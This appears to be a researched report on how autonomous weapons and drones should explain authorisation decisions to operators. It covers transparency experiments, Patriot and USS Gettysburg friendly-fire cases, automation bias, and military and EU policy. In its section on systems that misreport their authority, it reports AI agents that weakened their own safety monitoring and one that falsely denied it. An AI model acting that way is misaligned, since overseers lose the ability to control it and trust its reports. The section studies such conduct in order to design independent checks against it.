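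People who received explanations felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the handovers. Acceptance was equally high with and without explanations. Explanations did not increase trust, and after a handover caused by roadworks, trust fell among people who had received an explanation. They may have expected a self-driving car to cope with roadworks, in which case the explanation would have revealed a limit they had not considered.

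These were all ratings, so they cannot show whether explanations helped anyone to take over sooner or more safely. A driver's rating of trust would also not capture the practical use of explaining a refusal of authority. An operator who knows that an approval has lapsed can ask for a new one, whereas a driver who knows that roadworks caused the handover still has to drive.

### The results by outcome

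The table below leaves out the ship studies by Jose and colleagues and by Madsen and colleagues because they do not fit a simple comparison between displays. "No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Experiment | What the display added | Awareness | Trust | Workload | Speed | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyce and colleagues | Reasons, then predictions and uncertainty | Little change | Mixed | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
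| Selkowitz and colleagues | Motives, then predictions, then uncertainty | Better with predictions | Higher with predictions | No clear change | Not reported | Not reported |
| IMPACT, first experiment | Reasons, then predictions and uncertainty | Not reported | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | Better |
| IMPACT, second experiment | Predictions, then uncertainty | Not reported | Higher | No clear change | Slower | Better |
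| Wright and colleagues, first experiment | Reasons | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted |
| The same experiment | Age of information, on top of reasons | Noticed more of their surroundings | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | More wrong suggestions accepted |
| Car handover | Reasons | Felt they understood more | Lower after roadworks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

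The evidence for explanations is strongest for decisions. Decisions improved in both IMPACT experiments. They also improved in Wright and colleagues' first experiment, but not when the display added the age of the information. In all three experiments, the software was sometimes wrong and people could reject its advice, so the explanation could affect the outcome.

The results on workload are encouraging, but experiments with 15 or 20 people in each group can reliably detect only fairly large differences. Wright and colleagues calculated that their 60 participants gave them an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller increase in workload. The convoy task was also demanding with or without reasons, so one more line of text may have added little to the workload. In the desk experiment described earlier, people who checked an AI agent's requests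 did report much higher workload when the request came with more information.

Decision speed may depend on the display's layout. In the first IMPACT experiment, the display used text, a pie chart and the appearance of the vehicles on the map. In the second, where decisions were slower, most of the added information was in a separate area below the map. People may have needed the extra time to look back and forth, or to read more. A few more seconds may be worthwhile when choosing a plan but could be too long when trying to avoid a collision.

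The evidence on awareness is thin for the number of experiments. The 2018 review gives no awareness results for either IMPACT experiment. Awareness improved most clearly in the squad-robot experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues, when the display helped people look ahead. This supports warning operators before an approval expires.

### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because people had different information besides the explanation. Reasons helped Wright and colleagues' participants when they knew little about the alternative route, but not when the map already showed its hazards. The deck officer who ignored an explanation could also see the answer on the map. Reasons for authorisation should often help, because they can tell operators things they can't see elsewhere. A camera can show an operator that a boat is moving away, but not when the duty officer gave an approval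 or which rule headquarters has withheld.

The effect of an explanation also depends on how reliable the system is. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so a good explanation gave people grounds to trust it less. Jose and colleagues' simulation gave the ship the exact positions of other vessels, so its officers had no sensor errors to discover. If a system never makes mistakes, an explanation can save time or prevent needless overrides, but it cannot help anyone catch an error. Experiments with reliable and unreliable systems may therefore find opposite effects on trust even when the explanations work equally well.

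Researchers also mean different things by "transparent". Level 2 was a coloured zone in one experiment, a motive in another and a line about fog in a third. In Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment, showing uncertainty as auras around the icons on the squad robot's display brought no further benefit, but in the second IMPACT experiment people made their best decisions when the display included uncertainty. Wording can matter too. Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect than prescriptive ones. A refusal message might therefore work better if it states the age of the approval and the limit than if it only tells the operator to call the duty officer, although a good message could do both.

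Finally, results from simple automation may not carry over to systems that act more independently. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant automation. Transparency improved human performance in the first two, where the automation controlled individual components, but not in the third, where the automation took over the plant and carried out whole procedures, with its activity shown on separate displays. A drone that follows a boat, checks its approvals and decides where to stop is more like the third case.

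## When do explanations mislead operators?

An explanation can name the right rule and apply it correctly, yet mislead the operator because one of the facts behind it is wrong. For example, an air defence screen might show "Authorised: hostile track confirmed", where a track is the path radar plots for one object. The rule permits firing at hostile missiles, and the software has followed it exactly. But "confirmed" may mean only that the object's speed and direction passed a few tests. An operator who checks the rule will find nothing wrong, even though the message presents a guess based on sensor data as an established fact.

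Crews have shot at friendly aircraft after mistakes of this kind. Official investigators did not find that an explanation could have prevented the accident in any of the three cases below, but their findings in two of the cases show which facts the crews lacked.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards the battery's crew. The crew challenged it through Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer with a code, and got no reply. With about a minute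 to decide, they inferred that they were under attack and fired in self-defence.

US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado jet had complied with their rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The evidence was weaker than the symbol suggested. Programmers had based the criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, not on the threat from Iraq, and a Tornado starting its descent met those criteria. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery could send encrypted challenges (Mode 4), but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a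 radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

A short reason, such as "flight profile matches, no IFF reply", would only have repeated what the crew already believed. A fuller one could have added that nobody had tried Mode 1 and that the criteria were very broad. Some of the inquiry's findings suggest this might have helped. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, and that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. But it did not consider the effect of a different message. The Tornado most likely did not reply because of a power failure, which might have disabled Mode 1 as well.

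On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary of the investigation does not explain the mistake or specify the violations, so readers cannot tell whether a stated reason would have exposed the error. The case is still a warning against treating agreement between systems as confirmation, because two batteries with the same criteria can misidentify the same aircraft in the same way.

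The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on roughly one sortie in 20,000. US Patriot units made only 11 engagements, however, and 18% of them were against friends. Enemy missiles were so rare that a very small error rate per aircraft produced a large error rate per shot. A display that gave the software's accuracy over all tracks would therefore falsely reassure operators, who need to know how often a track with a given label turns out to be a friend.

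The Army had some of that information. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory report, describes a series of operational tests that had shown the software misclassifying tracks. The operators' training did not cover these results, and Patriot's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question".

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that both jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". Observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already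 landed. With Houthi drones and missiles in the air that night, the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

The cruiser's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment. Sometimes it displayed old data, which investigators called "stale IFF video", according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The people on watch did not know it was not working. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening.

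"Unknown" can mean that a system checked for signs of a friend and found none, or that it was unable to check. If the system had stated a reason, the crew could have known which it was. "Unknown: IFF data out of date" would have given them a fact that, according to the investigation, they lacked. However, the software would have had to detect that its own data was out of date, and neither account of the investigation indicates that it could.

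The crew might also have missed or dismissed the message. Investigators judged the decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain, who therefore already had reason to doubt it. People on the ship ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile, but the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and a lack of cohesion across the group, none of which better wording on a screen would have fixed.

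### Deference in experiments

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how strong this bias is when the advice is worthless. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

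| | Students in a laboratory (135) | Adults online (423) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first answer when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told everyone that it could be wrong. People deferred to it most when they were unsure. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. People were also less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

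The accuracy of 41.3% is hard to reconcile with the other results. Holbrook and colleagues report that people whose first answer was right were less likely to change it. If so, and if first answers were about as accurate in those trials as in the others, accuracy should not have fallen below about 45%, though even that would have been a large fall.

The participants were not soldiers, and the memory task does not resemble real target identification, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. Participants got no feedback on their answers, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was random. Because the robot gave verdicts without reasons, the experiment shows how strongly a bare "enemy" can sway an uncertain person, but not whether reasons would have increased or reduced that influence.

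Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and was labelled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

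People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds where the advice matched their answer, so the contrast with the robot study is smaller than it seems. Random advice disagrees about half the time, so the rate after disagreement could have been as high as 46%. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore be riskier than none, which matters for anyone planning a short training course. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

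Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, since changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible. Horowitz and Kahn also had no military sample, though they argue there is no reason to expect the public to differ from military personnel on a simple identification task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tests that assumption by comparing samples from the US Military Academy and the general public. It suggests that officers may show more bias because the pressure to decide quickly on an automated battlefield could lead them to delegate to systems they know to be fallible.

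Giving operators reasons does not reliably stop them from deferring to the system. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, summarises research in which explanations made people accept wrong recommendations more often. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. An operator can check "approval is 42 minutes old" against the duty officer's log in seconds, but cannot check "hostile track confirmed" without another source, so the second message encourages deference however clearly it is worded.

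### Showing the strongest reason against acting

A display can help operators catch a wrong fact by showing the best evidence against the action beside the reason for it. In the Tornado case, the screen might have read: "Matches anti-radiation missile. Against: the criteria are broad, Mode 1 not tried, no second source." The Patriot crew would have seen how little evidence supported the label, although they would still have had to decide within a minute.

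The evidence for this remedy is indirect. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong relied on bad suggestions significantly less than people who received ordinary explanations. Participants also tended to find the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, so crews might look for ways around them. In that research, people had to think of the objection themselves. A display that supplies one requires less thought, and crews may skip it as they skip other text, especially if the same objection appears every time.

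A system can flag a contradiction only when its sources disagree. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same direction. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But if every source agrees, the most a display can show without misleading the operator is a list of what nobody has checked, such as the position of the nearest friendly unit.

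### Old rules shown as current

A rule can go out of date just as a fact can. Suppose that at noon the port in the harbour example cuts the time an approval lasts from 30 minutes to 20, but the drone does not receive the change. At 12:10 its screen shows "Zone entry allowed. Approval is 25 minutes old; the limit is 30." The explanation accurately describes the rule the drone applied, but the approval has expired under the new limit, so the drone has no authority to enter.

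A similar problem arose before the Gettysburg shootdown, though it involved a plan rather than a rule of engagement. According to Air Force Times, the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved the carrier air wing's air defence brief for that night, and the brief did not reach every unit involved. In that situation, a unit may follow its instructions faithfully while other units follow different ones.

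The remedy is to show the source and age of each fact and of the rules. The harbour screen could add "Rules last confirmed with the port office at 11:40". The operator would then know that half an hour had passed without a check and could call the office, though the screen would still not show the new limit. A similar note would help with facts, since "no IFF reply, interrogator last tested six hours ago" is a weaker reason to fire than "no IFF reply" alone.

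Showing operators only the age of information can backfire, as it did in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, so the display should also give a limit, such as "rules must be confirmed every 15 minutes". Designers could also make the system refuse to act once that limit passes, but a drone that had lost its link would then stop working while nobody could renew its authority.

Adding detail can also cause problems. Puscas warns that displays meant to explain an AI system add their own complexities, which can compromise human control. Showing the source and age of every fact would soon fill a screen, so the designer has to choose the one or two facts on which the authorisation depends most and show these details only for them.

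### Checks that become a formality

A checklist protects an operator only while someone carries out the checks. The designers of the Authority Pathway foresaw that crews could come to depend on its checklist, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. In the closest parallel from combat, boards of inquiry quoted by Hawley criticised Patriot crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. Crews believed they were ready for combat because they performed the routines well, and their evaluations tested little else. This shows that an organisation can reward people for completing steps without ever finding out whether they understood them, though it doesn't prove that anyone ticked a box without looking.

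The usual remedy is to delay approval. The interface might disable the approval button for a few seconds, or withhold the system's recommendation until the operator has recorded their own judgement. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest them for life-or-death decisions. In the research reviewed in *AI Watchdog*, these measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in tasks with a single decision. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants with little inclination to think hard.

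Air defence officers raise the serious objection that a battery under missile attack may have no time to spare. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system whose operators trust its software. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 shows the benefit of responding quickly. Crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, at least eight successfully, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had really been facing an anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed them.

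But the Tornado case is also the best evidence for delay. The RAF inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. No other remedy in the three cases has such direct support from an investigation. The Defense Science Board accepted automation under heavy attack, but found the automatic approach poorly suited to a war with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and recommended more operator oversight and control.

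Both points can be true because the value of waiting depends on how much time is left and what information may arrive in that time. Suppose a missile would strike in 60 seconds and the battery must fire within 40 to stop it. A hold of 15 seconds leaves 25 in which to fire, and during the hold the missile may turn or another unit may reply. If the battery must fire within ten seconds, the same hold makes it fire too late. A display could show the latest safe moment to fire and what information is likely to arrive before then. A fixed minimum wait, such as the proposed statutory decision window, could not adjust to the time left unless it made exceptions for attacks that leave so little time.

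The deadline may also be wrong, because the software calculates it from the same track that it may have misidentified. If the software labelled a descending Tornado as a missile, it would calculate a false time of impact and give the operator a false sense of urgency.

### Systems that misreport their own authority

In the failures described so far, the system still correctly reports which rules it followed and on what facts, but AI agents can get even that wrong. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation for it.

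These were software agents at a company, not weapons, but both errors would matter in any system that explains its own authority. An agent that misreads an instruction as permission can cite the instruction accurately and still have no authority. Its explanation may sound convincing because it matches what the agent did. A false denial is worse, because an operator who asks "did you change the monitoring?" and is told no has no apparent reason to investigate further. Explanations therefore need to be faithful about whether a system acted, as well as why.

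The remedy is to take the explanation from an independent rule checker, a separate program that compares the proposed action with the rules and reports the result to the operator. If the agent proposed switching off a monitor, the checker would look for a rule that permits the change, find none and report that, without relying on the agent's interpretation of "finish the job". A log outside the agent's control would record what happened next. The checker has to be physically separate from the agent, or at least well protected from it, because an agent that can weaken its monitoring might also be able to weaken the checker.

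There is little direct evidence on this point either. In Anthropic's experiment with coding sessions, an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. This supports separate checking, but the check blocked commands without explaining them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether explanations from a checker would help operators understand more or simply lead them to defer to the checker instead of the agent.

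The checker also needs independent facts. If the harbour drone reports that no swimmer is near, a checker that relies on the drone's camera will confirm that the drone may enter. The checker should take the approval time from the port's own records and the swimmer's position from another camera. Separating only the rules would not have been enough in the Tornado case, because a second program with the same radar data, criteria and rules of engagement would also have found that the crew could fire.

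## What do law and official policy require operators to be told?

Official rules on autonomous systems mostly require training for operators, a display of the system's status and a way to stop it. Some also require information that helps a person interpret the system's output. None of the provisions quoted below explicitly requires telling an operator which authorisation rule allowed or blocked a particular action.

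### US Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

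A system can report its status without giving the reason for it, so a screen that showed "weapon inhibited" would arguably comply with the directive, even if the operator could not tell whether the target was on a no-strike list or a commander had withheld a rule. The directive's glossary does not define "transparent" or "status". A strict reviewer could therefore insist that the status of an inhibited weapon includes the cause, though the wording does not require that reading.

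The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required only "traceable" feedback on status and gave no example of what an understandable interface should show. The 2023 version also requires a weapon's technology and data to be "explainable by relevant personnel", transparent to them and open to their audit. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, connects this addition to deep learning, whose systems often have transparency problems. But the relevant personnel could be engineers or auditors, and the directive does not require anyone to explain anything to the operator during a mission.

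The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have trained to use the system in accordance with the law of war and with rules of engagement (ROE) that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". Because this training happens beforehand, it cannot cover a rule that headquarters changes after the drone has taken off.

Under one provision of the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before it continues. The drone swarm whose tanks had scattered might therefore have to get input from its operator. The directive doesn't specify what explanation the system should give at that point, but an operator who doesn't know which limit the weapon has reached has little basis for deciding how to respond.

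Before the services field most new autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the interface meets these requirements and that the interface and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This ought to mean a test with operators, although the directive sets no measure or pass mark. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive systems don't need the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The interface requirements still apply in these cases, but the three officials don't check them. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged the department to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent.

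The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the harbour drone even if a navy operated the drone. Human Rights Watch points out that the directive also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

### Whether the 2023 text still stands

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December 2026, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the result.

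The memorandum suggests what a revision might emphasise. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Neither transparency nor explainability is among the four properties, and an operator can monitor outcomes without learning the reasons for them. However, the revision must also ensure that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", which would be hard to demonstrate without a record of who authorised what. The memorandum also orders a training curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of AI, which fits the directive's reliance on preparation.

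US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits operators' judgement. Congress may also set its own requirements. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

### Talks at the United Nations

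No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has worked on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon. On 4 September 2026, the group adopted by consensus a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls this a significant diplomatic breakthrough.

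The report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This wording does not require operators to be told about status, reasons or rules, but it would determine which weapons any later duty to inform operators covers. Because the system need only be "capable" of attacking without intervention, the category would seem to include a drone that could attack by itself but whose operator approves every attack. Such a duty could therefore protect people who approve attacks as well as people who only supervise.

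The characterisation also covers any "combination" of weapons and components "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. The group's chair considered the meaning unchanged, but EJIL: Talk! questions this, citing the example of a network in which one sensor finds a target, another part validates it and a third carries out the attack. Each part's role can change with the circumstances. A manual would therefore have no fixed system to describe, and a display would have to identify the source of each fact for every attack.

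States then met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to consider the next step, as Travers (2026) had previewed in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). For now, what a military operator must be told depends on national policy and the general law of armed conflict.

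### British military policy

The British Ministry of Defence sets its requirements for AI in JSP 936, a 2024 policy that applies the ministry's ethical principles. Under the "understanding" principle, AI systems and their outputs must be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and designers must build in ways to achieve this.

This goes further than the American wording in one respect. A refusal to fire is an output, and an operator who knows only that the weapon is inhibited has not understood that output. But the word "appropriately" leaves whoever approves the system to decide how much the operator must understand. A project team could decide that a drone operator needs to know which condition failed, or that a general explanation of the software during training is enough.

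### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A weapon display is therefore outside its scope, but a system that serves both a navy and a port can fall within it.

Article 13 requires the operation of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, must receive instructions that cover the system's capabilities, limitations and accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who carry out that oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system.

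Interpreting an output correctly will often require knowing the reason for it, but the Act does not require the system to give a reason each time. Article 86 does give people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A person refused a loan can therefore have a clearer right to reasons than the bank employee who supervises the software.

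Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 13 and 14 were to apply from 2 August 2026 to a list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Designers can check the consolidated text for the dates in force, which depend on whether, and in what form, that amendment is adopted.

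The dates matter less for many autonomous vehicles because Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly where the AI is a safety component of a car, a drone or a ship's equipment covered by the EU's existing product laws. Instead, the EU has to take these articles into account when it writes future rules for those sectors.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detail than the Act. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. Developers should present explanations for end users in a "clear and unambiguous form", with a suitable level of detail and at a time when the user can act on them. They should also indicate how reliable the output is.

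This guidance comes closest to requiring an explanation during use. Because it addresses timing, it would rule out a message that reaches the harbour operator only after the boat has gone. But it is not binding, and it covers explanations of an AI system's output in general. If software advises a pilot to avoid an area, "storm ahead" and "closed airspace ahead" would both explain the advice, but only the second would be about authority.

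### A standard graded by audience

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, grades transparency separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. A system can therefore score well for investigators, because it keeps a full log, and badly for the operator. In outline, the levels for users are:

| Level | What the user gets |
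|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency |
| 1 | Written information on how the system works, with example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A "brief and immediate explanation" of the latest activity, on request |
| 4 | An account of what the system would do in a given situation, on request |
| 5 | Continuous explanation, adapted to the user and the situation |

Levels 3 and 4 resemble the "why" and "what if" questions from research on access control. It is less certain that they cover "why not" questions, because a drone's refusal to enter a zone may not count as an action. A buyer who wants refusals explained should require that in the contract as well as specifying a level.

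IEEE 7001 is useful to a buyer because it defines levels of transparency that an inspector can check. Directive 3000.09 and the AI Act both use the word "transparent" without defining levels, so a manufacturer could claim to satisfy either with features anywhere from level 1 to level 5 on the IEEE 7001 scale.

### When a person exercises judgement

These differences reflect a dispute about when a human decides to use force. On one view, the decision is made when a commander activates the weapon, knowing what it will do and where. The commander would therefore need good training and a thorough briefing, but explanations during the mission would be optional.

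Directive 3000.09 implies that human judgement before activation can be enough. It requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", yet defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out. According to the Arms Control Association, the 2023 text, like the original, does not clarify what "appropriate levels" means.

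Good practical arguments support this view. A commander planning a mission has time, legal advisers and a complete set of rules, while an operator in the middle of an attack may have seconds. A radio link can fail, and an underwater drone that is out of contact can't send its operator an explanation. People who must approve every step also tend to stop reading what they approve.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants people to keep understanding and controlling autonomous weapons during use. Its 2021 position calls for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to apply force against people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration and area, together with "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". It reasons that whoever activates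 an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where. The law of armed conflict also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, which is hard for someone who receives no information after activation.

What operators need to be told depends largely on how much the facts can change between activation and attack. A torpedo that reaches a known warship in three minutes leaves little time for change, although the ship could still surrender. During a drone's ten-hour patrol, its approvals may expire, its map of friendly units may become outdated and the rules themselves may change. An operator can learn from a briefing that an approval lasts 30 minutes, but not that a particular approval has just run out. For long missions with a working link, the ICRC's view is the more convincing.

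Even the activation view requires some explanation during use. Under the directive, a weapon that reaches one of its limits may request more input from the operator, who then has to make a new judgement. Operators under continuous control need the briefing just as much, since nobody can learn 40 rules of engagement during an attack.

### A five-second minimum

A proposal from April 2026 would legally require a decision window of at least five seconds, to stop approval from becoming a reflex. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, an operator would need that long just to read the harbour drone's 19-word refusal message, with no time left to check it. In the experiment with AI agents' requests, people took a median of 16 seconds over even the shortest description. A minimum wait also gives the operator no more information, so someone who sees only "hostile" for five seconds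 has no better grounds for a decision than someone who sees it for two.

One objection is that there is not always enough time when defensive systems are in use, such as when a ship faces several missiles at once. Lawmakers could make an exception for these cases, modelled on the one in Directive 3000.09. The directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and select only materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people.

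Such an exception would depend on the system identifying the threat correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have claimed the exception in good faith. They had about a minute to decide, so a five-second rule would not have delayed them anyway.
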